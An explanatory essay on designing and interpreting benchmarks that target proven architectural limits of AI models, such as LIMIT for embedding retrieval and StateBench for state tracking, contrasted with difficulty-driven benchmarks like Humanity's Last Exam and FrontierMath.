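# Benchmarks that target proven limits of AI models: how to design them, test their realism and read their results

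## What a proven limit says about a model

A benchmark for AI models is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, which lets researchers compare models. Most researchers who build benchmarks collect tasks that current models get wrong. A few build limit-targeting benchmarks, which start from a proof that models of a certain design cannot compute some function and turn that function into a task that looks easy to a person. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) introduced LIMIT, which asks a search system simple questions such as who likes apples. StateBench, from November 2026, tests whether a model can work out the final state of a system after a sequence of updates. To interpret a low score on either benchmark, a reader has to know what the underlying proof covers, which is usually less than a one-line summary of the result suggests.

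### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A perceptron, a kind of neural network from the late 1950s, multiplies each input by a weight (w₁ and w₂), adds the two products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ and 0 if it does not. A perceptron that computed exclusive-or would have to meet four conditions, one for each possible input:

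- 0,0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ
- 0,1 must give 1, so w₂ > θ
- 1,0 must give 1, so w₁ > θ
- 1,1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. By the first condition, θ is not negative, so 2θ is at least θ. Then w₁ + w₂ > θ, which contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights and threshold satisfies all four. The textbook chapter *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* gives essentially this argument and credits the result to Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Researchers later disputed what the book meant for neural networks.

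One extra unit between input and output removes the obstacle. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) describe a "hidden" unit that adds the two inputs and has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only for 1,1. The output unit also adds the inputs, subtracts 2 if the hidden unit is on, and has a threshold of 0.5. It switches on for 0,1 and 1,0, where its sum is 1, and stays off for 0,0, where the sum is 0, and for 1,1, where the sum is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

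They also note that a network without hidden units could solve the task if it had a third input that is 1 whenever the other two are both 1. Whether the limit applies can therefore depend on how the task presents its input.

### A statement about a class of models

The perceptron proof establishes a representational limit, which means that, under stated assumptions, no setting of a model class's parameters computes a given function. A model class here means every network of one design, whatever its weights. More data and longer training cannot overcome the limit, because the proof covers every set of weights they could produce. But the proof guarantees only that each model gets at least one answer wrong. A perceptron with both weights at 1 and a threshold of 0.5 gets three of the four exclusive-or cases right, so it would score 75% on a benchmark.

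A model with a different design may not have the limit at all. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), compares two designs for language models. Transformers, the basis of nearly all large language models, use attention layers, in which each position in a text draws on other positions. Linear recurrent networks read the text in order and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Transformers cannot represent state tracking robustly. Linear recurrent networks can, but their fixed-size memory makes copying and recall hard. A hybrid with both kinds of layer can express problems related to running code that neither design can express alone. The proofs of limits on state tracking therefore apply to particular designs, not to language models in general.

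They also concern idealized versions of those designs. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) lists ten ways in which theorists' definitions of a transformer differ, any of which might change a result. Five assumptions matter most when applying a theorem to a benchmark.

The first thing to check in a proven limit is which part of the model's size it holds fixed. In the newer survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) hold the number of layers and attention heads constant while the input grows. In document search, the fixed quantity is the length of the vectors. Such a theorem doesn't settle whether a somewhat larger model could handle the particular inputs in a test.

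A proven limit can depend on numerical precision, the number of bits in which a model stores each intermediate value. A transformer that averages over n positions gives each of them a weight of 1/n, and with a fixed number of bits that weight rounds to zero once n is large enough. For this reason, Merrill and Sabharwal call fixed-precision transformers a fundamentally weak variant in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). They add that in theory these transformers cannot recognize a run of a's followed by equally many b's, which transformers do in practice. Many theorists therefore let the number of bits grow with the logarithm of the input length. Unlimited precision is also unrealistic, since it can give the model considerable power that no real machine has.

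Theorems about transformers usually let the input grow without bound because, as Strobl and colleagues explain, setting a maximum length makes every set of strings finite and removes many of the distinctions between easy and hard problems. A typical theorem therefore shows that every transformer of some kind fails at *some* length, but not whether that length is 50 symbols or 50 billion. Strobl and colleagues defend the use of unbounded inputs by noting that real input limits keep growing, and that transformers already fail to learn parity (whether a string contains an odd number of 1s) on strings of 2 to 50 symbols. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because failing to learn a function doesn't show that a transformer can't represent it, and parity is the best illustration of this.

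Many limits hold only for a single forward pass, in which the model reads the input and answers at once. A model that writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, feeds each step back in as new input. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect results showing that the known upper bounds do not change if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that if it may grow polynomially, one standard type of transformer can solve exactly the problems that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. Anyone who bases a benchmark on a one-pass theorem must either keep models from writing out intermediate steps or stop using the theorem to predict their scores.

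Finally, some limits rest on an unproved conjecture. For example, transformers probably cannot decide in one pass, for sequences of every length, whether a sequence of rearrangements of five objects returns them to their original order. But the proof assumes that two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. Nearly all complexity theorists believe they are, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open even the weaker question of whether TC⁰ differs from the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time.

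### What two papers proved about parity

Parity is exclusive-or extended to strings of any length. It is hard for a network because changing any single symbol changes the answer. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved two quite different results about parity.

One result proves that the task is impossible for transformers with hard attention, where each attention head takes its value from the single highest-scoring position. For any such transformer, Hahn fixes a small share of the input bits so that they attract the attention of one layer after another. The output then depends on at most a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the string is. Flipping a bit that no longer matters changes the correct answer but not the output. The proof holds even if the model computes with unlimited precision. It does not extend to every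 simple task. A hard-attention transformer can check that a string contains only 1s, because one head can search for a 0.

Hahn proved a weaker limit for transformers with soft attention, the kind used in practice, which blends the values at all positions. Changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. The model's predictions for odd and even strings therefore become more similar as strings get longer, and its cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the right answer a low probability, approaches the level of guessing. Such a model could still be right every time by a tiny margin. Hahn acknowledges this fairly openly, explaining that proving limits on soft attention as strong as those on hard attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. In the abstract, however, Hahn makes the stronger claim that with either kind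 of attention the model "cannot model periodic finite-state languages", the family to which parity belongs. A benchmark author who read only the abstract would probably think the proof shows more than it does.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a soft-attention transformer that recognizes parity at every length. It has two layers, two heads and vectors of nine numbers. The first layer averages over the whole string, which gives k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n the number of positions. A small feed-forward step then marks the position whose index equals k. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the difference between their outputs is positive exactly when k is odd. The transformer made no errors when they tested it on strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Its confidence shrinks as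 strings get longer, as Hahn's lemma requires. For even n, the size of the output score is proportional to 1/n².

The two papers are consistent. Hahn ruled out perfect accuracy for hard attention, and ruled out confidence that persists as inputs get longer for soft attention with smooth operations. Chiang and Cholak showed that soft attention can reach perfect accuracy. They also recovered the confidence by removing a small constant that software adds to the model's normalization step for numerical stability. Hahn's lemma still holds when that constant is present, as it is in all practical systems.

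Their construction also depends on exact arithmetic, because it averages over the whole string. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed precision confines transformers to a class of circuits called AC⁰, and parity is a classic problem outside that class. Whether a transformer can compute parity therefore depends on the assumptions made about the transformer, including its precision.

Training may not find a solution even when one is proven to exist. Chiang and Cholak trained models with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as their construction for parity, but none learned parity under the many settings they tried. The weight that computes k/n must be almost exactly 1, and near that value the cross-entropy oscillates so rapidly that gradient descent, which adjusts weights by following the local slope, would struggle to recover the solution even from a nearby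 starting point.

### Four reasons for a wrong answer

When a model gets a task wrong, a representational limit is one possible explanation among at least four.

A model may fail a task because its model class cannot represent the solution. When a perceptron fails at exclusive-or, this explanation needs no further evidence. No other explanation is needed either, because the perceptron's training rule provably finds working weights whenever they exist.

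No guarantee of that sort covers networks with hidden units, so training may miss a solution that the class contains. Rumelhart and colleagues trained small networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and two runs got stuck. After 6,587 presentations of each input, one of those networks still output 0.5 for two of the four cases, though a larger learning rate let it escape. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to decide whether a string begins with a 1, which a simple construction can do at every length. After training on strings of length 10, the models did hardly better than chance on strings of length 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length fixed the problem. Anyone who saw only the first results and knew that Hahn's lemma also applies to this task could easily have attributed the failure to the lemma.

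A model may also be able to solve a task but fail because of the prompt or the required format. Some embedding models, for example, are meant to be given a short instruction before each query, and a test that omits it does not measure the model's ability.

The fourth possibility is that the test is faulty. For example, *Training Hidden Units with Back Propagation* reverses the inequality in its formula for the perceptron's output, although the surrounding prose has it right. A benchmark author who generated answers from the formula would mark models' correct answers wrong.

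Several of these causes can operate at once. A transformer might fail at parity because it lacks the necessary precision, because training never found the right weights, or for both reasons, and its score would be the same in each case.

### Retrieval with three documents

LIMIT tests retrieval, the task of finding the documents that answer a query. Three one-line documents are enough to introduce the terms. Ada likes apples and figs, Ben likes apples and plums, and Cleo likes figs and plums. A relevance matrix records which document answers which query:

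| Query | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who likes apples? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Who likes figs? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Who likes plums? | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A single-vector embedding model separately turns each query and each document into one vector, a list of d numbers. The search system scores a document by multiplying its vector and the query's vector entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives their dot product. Top-k retrieval returns the k documents with the highest scores. Recall@k is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among those k. If the system answers the apples query with Ada and Cleo, its recall@2 is one half.

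Two dimensions are enough for a perfect score here. The documents can be spaced evenly around a circle, with Ada at (0, 1), Ben at (−0.87, −0.5) and Cleo at (0.87, −0.5). The query for apples then points directly away from Cleo, at (−0.87, 0.5), so Ada and Ben each score about 0.5 and Cleo scores −1. The other two queries work the same way.

The task is impossible in one dimension because the documents lie on a line and a query can only rank them from one end or the other. The middle document is always in the top two, so no query can retrieve the two end documents together. This is a complete limit theorem for single-vector retrieval, but it lowers the score surprisingly little. The best one-dimensional model answers two queries perfectly and retrieves one of the two correct documents for the third, for an average recall@2 of 83%.

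The theorem does not apply to other ways of searching. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In effect, each word in the vocabulary has its own dimension, so a search for "apples" finds both Ada and Ben. A multi-vector model keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), matches each query token with the most similar token in the document, and sums the similarity scores. A cross-encoder takes the query and document together as input and outputs a score directly. It is more flexible but much slower, because the model has to run again for every query-document pair.

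For large collections, Weller and colleagues prove a general lower bound on the number of dimensions d. Suppose that every set of k documents out of n must be the top k for some query, with a gap of at least 2γ between the scores of relevant and irrelevant documents. For vectors of length one, d must then be at least ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ), where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The bound grows without limit as n grows, so for every dimension there is some task that vectors of that dimension cannot solve.

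Whether the bound rules out success depends on the task and the embedding's dimension. With γ at 0.1, roughly typical according to the paper, a model needs at least 3,296 dimensions to be able to return any set of 1,000 documents out of a million, but the minimum for any pair is only 12. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 dimensions. If a model of that size failed on the pairs, the bound would not explain why.

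## How these benchmarks differ from benchmarks made to be hard

Benchmarks made to be hard collect problems that current models or most people get wrong. They are good for comparing the strength of systems but poor for finding out why a system fails. A company choosing between two language models usually needs one of these benchmarks. But if its search engine keeps missing documents, the company needs a test that can tell poor training from an unsuitable design, so that it can decide whether to retrain its embedding model or replace it with another kind of system.

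### Questions that current models get wrong

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 questions across dozens of subjects, because leading models already scored above 90% on older academic tests. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes.

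The difficulty comes largely from a filter, described in the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Several leading models tried each question before any human reviewer saw it. An exact-answer question went to review only if the models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did worse on average than random guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Expert reviewers then refined these questions and chose the final set.

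At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. The organizers say the low scores are "partially by design". More than four in five attempts to stump the models failed, so models of that generation could handle much of what experts thought might be too hard for them. The 8.0% score covers only the questions left after filtering. The organizers attribute even the few correct answers largely to chance, since a model may miss a question during filtering and get it right later. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

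Scores rose quickly from 8%. GPT-5 reached 25.3% in the organizers' testing. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, both with tools. Tools account for an unknown part of the rise. The preprint called the exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind", but the *Nature* version calls it only "an expert-level" one.

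FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark by the research organization Epoch AI, is designed around what specialists find hard. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a review of mathematical reasoning in language models, reports that more than 70 mathematicians helped build it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the problems are unpublished, and the first three tiers range from undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students. Tier 4 is research-level. A mathematician who wrote problems for it recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that every answer had to be a single exact number of some 20 digits or more, however abstract the question. Such answers are easy to grade and very unlikely to be guessed by luck.

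The same mathematician remembers that models solved 2% of the original benchmark, and that people expected it to be safe for years. Within months they were solving 10 to 25%, and Epoch commissioned Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) quotes Epoch's suggestion that AI might not solve some of the new problems "for decades". Models solved about 5% of Tier 4 at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In May 2026 the AI co-mathematician, a system of agents that could call a model any number of times, solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, adds that AI had by then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier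 saturated.

The last two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 12, 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the 50 Tier 4 problems, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. A model that reasoned perfectly would probably have lost marks on the old version. It is hard to check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist several days, and this affects every difficulty-driven benchmark near the edge of human knowledge.

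Developers may also have seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. But Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Leaked answers should have produced the opposite pattern, although with so few problems the gap could be due to chance.

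Once models solve a benchmark made to be hard, its makers usually look for harder questions. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and four other models scored zero.

### Hard searches

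Retrieval has difficulty-driven benchmarks too. Weller and colleagues describe three of them to explain why they built LIMIT differently.

Queries in QUEST combine categories with logical operators, as in "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". The benchmark has 3,357 queries over 325,000 documents, with 20 relevant documents per query. In BRIGHT, recognizing that a document is relevant takes reasoning. In one of its tasks, the query is a programming puzzle, and the system must find other puzzles that share a step, such as the same algorithmic technique. BrowseComp tests agents that search the web, and its questions set five or more conditions, including numerical ranges.

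A low score on any of these can have many causes. On QUEST, a model might treat "or" as "and", or it might not know that George Sand wrote a certain book. On BRIGHT, it might match a puzzle's story but miss the algorithm that solves it. An agent can fail at BrowseComp because it searches badly, gives up early or misreads a page it found.

Low scores on QUEST could also come from vectors that are too short, but the dimension bound of Weller and colleagues gives little reason to suspect this. They calculate that the collection contains about 7 × 10⁹¹ possible sets of 20 documents. But the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so with a γ of 0.1, it requires only 89 dimensions for a model that can return every one of those sets. Large embedding models have thousands. The bound is loose, so the true requirement would be higher, but a low QUEST score doesn't show that a model has too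 few dimensions.

High scores are just as hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5% on BrowseComp. But an agent can search for each condition in a question separately and combine the results, so its success doesn't show that a single vector could represent the whole question.

LIMIT leaves out operators, reasoning and multiple conditions, so its difficulty should come from the variety of document sets that the model has to return.

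### Weaknesses that nobody had proved

Some older tests fall between these two kinds of benchmark. They measure simple abilities that models were seen to lack, but their makers had no proof that the models couldn't have them.

In 2015 Jason Weston and colleagues at Facebook released bAbI, 20 question-answering tasks that a program generated by simulating a small world. A typical story says that Mary went to the bathroom and John moved to the hallway, then asks where Mary is. Other tasks test counting, simple deduction or finding a path. Weston and colleagues meant each task to isolate one skill that a system needs to understand language, and they counted 95% accuracy as a pass. Their best model failed several tasks. By the end of 2016 Mikael Henaff and colleagues had a network that passed all 20 when trained on 10,000 examples of each. It was still far from understanding ordinary text, because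 the simulated stories used few words and kinds of sentence.

Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS in 2019 to test whether models relied on a shortcut. Models of the time were good at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but they suspected that the models often just checked whether the two sentences shared words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second doesn't follow from the first. Models that did well on the standard test were usually wrong on pairs like this.

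McCoy and colleagues then added similar examples to the training data, and the models improved greatly. The first scores were therefore not evidence of an architectural limit. The same architecture could represent a better rule, but the original data contained too few examples that required one.

The following year Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, a method borrowed from software engineering for writing such tests systematically. Some of its tests check a basic ability. Others check that a harmless change to the input, such as a different name, doesn't change the answer, or that a meaningful change shifts the answer in the right direction. Commercial tools for detecting sentiment mostly failed on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." CheckList was built to find bugs for developers to fix, and its results give no reason to think that any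 of them is permanent.

### The kinds compared

Like limit-targeting benchmarks, these older tests use tasks that people find easy and are meant to isolate one ability at a time.

| | Difficulty-driven | Built on an observed weakness | Limit-targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where items come from | Experts write them; makers often drop those that models solve | Researchers notice an error and write templates around it | A program generates them from a construction based on a theorem |
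| What a person finds | Hard, often even for specialists | Easy | Easy in short cases, tedious in long ones |
| What a low score suggests | The system is too weak, for any of many reasons | The system lacks a skill or relies on a shortcut | The design cannot represent the answer, if the theorem covers the test |
| Which remedy should work | A stronger model or more training | Training examples that contradict the shortcut | A different architecture or procedure |
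| How the test wears out | Models improve, or questions leak | Developers train on the pattern | People use systems that the theorem does not cover |
| Does it rank by general strength? | Fairly well | Not reliably | Often not |

For anyone deciding how to spend money, the most important difference is how to fix a failure. More training examples fixed the failures on HANS, but they would be a poor first choice for StateBench, where a change of architecture can help. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), which introduced StateBench, reports results for models of 275 million parameters trained directly on the task. On the hardest level, transformers did not fully learn even sequences of the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent models of the same size learned those lengths perfectly, though they still failed on much longer ones.

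Generated items are also more likely to have correct answers. A program that swaps variables tracks their final state, so nobody has to spend days checking each answer. But a bug in the program can make thousands of answers wrong in the same way.

A difficulty-driven benchmark ranks models roughly by general strength because its questions require many different abilities. Four models in OpenAI's tables have scores on both Humanity's Last Exam and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Their order is the same on both, except that the middle two, whose scores are close on each, swap places. The ranking also depends on subject matter, since GPT-6 Astra is first on FrontierMath but last on Humanity's Last Exam. Filtering can distort the ranking too, because it removes questions that the models used as filters would have answered correctly.

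LIMIT produces a very different order. BM25, a keyword method from the 1990s, finds 93.6% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results, while the best single-vector neural model finds 18.9%. Weller and colleagues also compare six neural models' scores on LIMIT and BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, and the two rankings are almost unrelated. Qwen3 Embed is the best of the six on BEIR but second-worst on LIMIT, while Promptriever is second-worst on BEIR but best on LIMIT. The rank correlation is about 0.03, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Six models are too few to prove that the two abilities are unrelated, but choosing a general search system by its LIMIT score would be a considerable risk.

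### Does a proven limit stop a benchmark from saturating?

A benchmark based on a proof is guaranteed to stay hard only for systems that satisfy the proof's assumptions, and test-takers can usually use other systems. It may therefore not stay hard for longer than Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which became much easier within two years.

The small version of LIMIT was saturated for language models from the start, though it remained hard for the embedding models it was meant to test. In the paper that introduced LIMIT, Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents together with all 1,000 queries, and the model answered every query correctly. Gemini read the documents and queries together, so it never had to compress each one into a separate vector.

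A test that is too small can also saturate, even for systems of the design that the theorem describes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) presents three tasks, kept as simple as possible for people and motivated partly by the theoretical limits of transformers. In LinearWorld, three people in a line swap places up to ten times, and the model must say whether one is now to the left or right of another. After ten swaps, GPT-3.5 was right 53% of the time, slightly worse than always giving the more common answer. GPT-4o was right in all 50 trials, even without being told to reason step by step.

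Both models are transformers, so a limit shared by all transformers can't explain why one failed and the other succeeded. The known limits also concern sequences of unbounded length, and this task has only ten swaps. Three people are too few as well, because the limit on tracking rearrangements, which rests on a conjecture, applies to five objects. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that an idealized transformer can track systems as simple as three people changing places, at any length.

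StateBench avoids both problems by including harder kinds of update and sequences of up to 64,000 assignments. It tested four commercial models from late 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. All four did well on the two easier levels. On the two harder ones, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The harder levels are far from saturated for now, but the one-pass theorems do not rule out success, because these models can write out intermediate steps.

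## Turning a theorem into a simple task

LIMIT starts from the geometric claim that, with vectors of a fixed length, some sets of documents can never be the top results of any query. The claim is about a table of ones and zeros and involves no language, so nobody can run it directly on a search engine. Weller and colleagues had to choose a table and write documents and queries for which it is the correct answer key. They released the test in August 2025. The version that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026 uses a different theorem but keeps the same task.

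### Choosing the answer key

Every query in LIMIT has two relevant documents, which keeps the design simple and matches familiar question-answering datasets such as HotpotQA. The main decision is therefore which pairs of documents to ask for. Weller and colleagues formed every possible pair from a small group. They wanted about 1,000 queries, enough for statistically stable scores but few enough to run quickly. Since 45 documents give 990 pairs and 46 give 1,035, they used 46 documents and kept 1,000 of the pairs.

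They chose this pattern by intuition, expecting a test to get harder as more of its queries share documents. They could not prove that the all-pairs pattern is the hardest, because the mathematical quantity that would settle the question is notoriously hard to determine.

The all-pairs pattern was compared with three looser ones: random pairs from the whole collection, a chain in which each query shares one document with the next, and pairs with no documents in common. GritLM, an embedding model with 4,096 dimensions, found 57% to 63% of the relevant documents in its first 100 results on the looser patterns, but only 10% on the all-pairs pattern. The other single-vector models also dropped sharply, while BM25 fell only from about 96% to 93%.

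The intuition was therefore right about which of the four patterns is hardest for these models. The reason is less clear, because the patterns differ in how the queried items are spread over the documents as well as in the number of combinations. When the pairs are separate, 2,000 documents are relevant to some query, and each contains one queried item. In the all-pairs version, 46 documents contain about 43 queried items each. A closer comparison would use 23 separate pairs of documents, with 43 queried items shared within each pair. Each document would then contain about as many queried items as in the all-pairs version, but the model would need to return only 23 different pairs.

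### Writing the documents

Weller and colleagues made each document a list of things that one person likes. People can like many things, and one preference doesn't rule out another, since a person can like Hawaiian pizza and dislike pepperoni. A test built on birthplaces or ages would have to avoid contradictions.

They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a list of things people might like. Over several rounds, they had it remove duplicates and general terms that cover other items. They also checked the queries BM25 got most wrong for remaining overlaps. This left 1,850 items. The cleaning matters because overlapping items can make the answer key wrong. If one person liked "pizza" and another "Hawaiian pizza", a sensible reader would return both people for a query about pizza, but the key would mark the second one wrong.

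For realism, they also limited each person to liking fewer than 50 things, which keeps the documents short, and limited each query to one thing.

The earlier example with Ada, Ben and Cleo can be built in the same way:

1. List all the pairs of people: Ada and Ben, Ada and Cleo, Ben and Cleo.
2. Give each pair an item of its own: apples, figs and plums.
3. Add each item to the lists of both people in the pair, so that Ada, for example, likes apples and figs.
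4. Turn each item into a query, such as "Who likes apples?"
5. Pad the lists to equal length with items that no query asks about. Ada might also like chess, and Ben and Cleo might like jazz.
6. Add people who like only padding items. Dov likes chess, jazz and kites, so he is never a correct answer.

The people in LIMIT have random first and last names from public lists, so a name gives no hint of what its owner likes. Weller and colleagues wanted a collection that was hard but still fairly small, and the full version has 50,000 documents. Only 46 of these are ever relevant, and the other 49,954 describe people like Dov. They also released a small version with only the 46 relevant documents.

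The padding has to come from the about 850 items that no query mentions. Otherwise, a third person would like a queried item and the answer key would be wrong. As a result, each queried item appears in exactly two of the 50,000 documents, while a padding item appears in nearly 3,000 on average. This strongly favors BM25, which gives rare words more weight.

### The first scores

Weller and colleagues tested six single-vector models at their full length, along with BM25 and GTE-ModernColBERT, a multi-vector model in the style of the earlier ColBERT system. The scores are percentages.

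| Model | Dimensions | Full, recall@2 | Full, recall@100 | Small, recall@2 | Small, recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever Llama3 8B | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embed | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 29.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 Embed | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 19.4 | 76.0 |
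| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 | one per vocabulary word | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

No single-vector model reaches 20% on the full version, even with 100 guesses at two documents.

Weller and colleagues also shortened each model's vectors and found that scores generally rose with length. Promptriever scores 0.1% with 32 dimensions, 12.8% with 1,024 and 18.9% with 4,096. They conclude that performance depends crucially on the number of dimensions. However, they acknowledge that shortening vectors also harms models that weren't trained for it. Something besides length must matter too, because Promptriever scores four times as high as Qwen3 Embed with the same 4,096 dimensions. They suggest that training on varied instructions helped Promptriever use more of its dimensions.

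Recall@100, the headline measure, is an odd choice for a test of combinations. Only 46 documents are ever relevant, so a system that ranked those same 46 first for every query would score 100% without telling any two queries apart. It could do this with a single dimension, by placing the 46 at one end of a line and all the other documents at the other. The low recall@100 scores therefore can't be due to having too few dimensions to represent 1,000 different pairs. Recall@2 is the measure that requires a model to return the right pair.

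On the small version, guessing gives a recall@20 of 43%, because 20 is 43% of the 46 documents. As Weller and colleagues stress, no single-vector model solves this version even at recall@20, though Promptriever comes within three percentage points. Single-vector models fail more clearly at recall@2, where Promptriever gets 54.3% and BM25 gets 97.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gets a perfect score on this version, so a neural model can answer the questions.

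The small version also raises doubts about whether geometry explains LIMIT's difficulty. Weller and colleagues could fit every pair of 46 documents into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly on the answers, and *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) later found that geometry is not the main source of the difficulty.

### Scores since then

Newer single-vector models have not beaten Promptriever's 2025 score. Mixedbread's *Beyond the Limit*, a product announcement from a company that sells search software, reports lower recall@100 on the full version for four commercial models: 8.95% for Voyage 4 Large, 6.9% for the March 2026 version of Gemini Embedding 2, 5.7% for Cohere Embed 4 and 4.95% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

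Mixedbread reports 98.0% for its own multi-vector model, Wholembed v3, which would make it the first neural embedding model to beat BM25 on LIMIT. The company had an interest in the result. LIMIT was a main goal during development, although Mixedbread says it didn't run the model on the test until it was preparing the release. Its table also lists BM25's recall@2 from the original paper as recall@5, which makes BM25 look slightly weaker than it is.

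Two tests of the same multi-vector model gave very different scores. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran GTE-ModernColBERT and got a recall@100 of 87.2%, compared with 54.8% in the original paper, and a recall@10 of 84.3%, compared with 34.6%. *Latent Terms*, their paper, describes these results as a reproduction of the earlier ones and doesn't comment on the gap. Three of the four researchers work at Mixedbread, so an independent run would be useful. Until there is one, it is safer to say only that multi-vector models do far better than single-vector ones on LIMIT, without saying by how much.

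### Looking for shortcuts

A simple task may have a simple trick that solves it. Weller and colleagues looked for one by building a program that treats each complete item, such as "Hawaiian pizza", as a single token and ranks documents with TF-IDF, an older method related to BM25. The program scored 100% on every version of the task. They left it out of their charts because it only reverses the task's construction, by looking up which two documents the generator put an item into.

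The perfect score still confirms that every query has an answer in the text and that the key matches the documents. But the program compares strings, so it would also score 100% if "pizza" and "Hawaiian pizza" were both on the list. Only someone who checks what the items mean can find such errors.

BM25 uses nearly the same trick, but it splits items into words, so it probably loses its last few points on items that share a word with others. Its score of 93.6% therefore shows that matching words is enough to solve LIMIT, not that BM25 is good at the kind of search people use embeddings for.

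To remove this advantage, Weller and colleagues made a version with synonyms, in which the query and the document use different words for the same thing. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and the score of Qwen3 Embed, a neural model, fell by 38.9%. If both falls are relative to the original recall@100, BM25 ends up at about 10% or lower and Qwen3 Embed at about 3%. Most of the original gap between them came from shared words. The synonyms made the task harder for both, so a low score on this version could mean that a model cannot represent the pairs or that it does not recognize the synonyms.

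Generative retrieval systems exposed the same weakness in the test. In these systems, a language model responds to a query by writing short strings that occur in the collection, and the system ranks the documents that contain them. Bracher (2026), in *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, tried two such systems, SEAL and MINDER, without training them on LIMIT. With a modified search procedure, they reached a recall@2 of 91.7% and 95.8% on the full version, better than BM25's 85.7%. Bracher explains that each item is enough to identify the complete set of relevant documents, so a system only has to write "quokkas" and look up where the word occurs.

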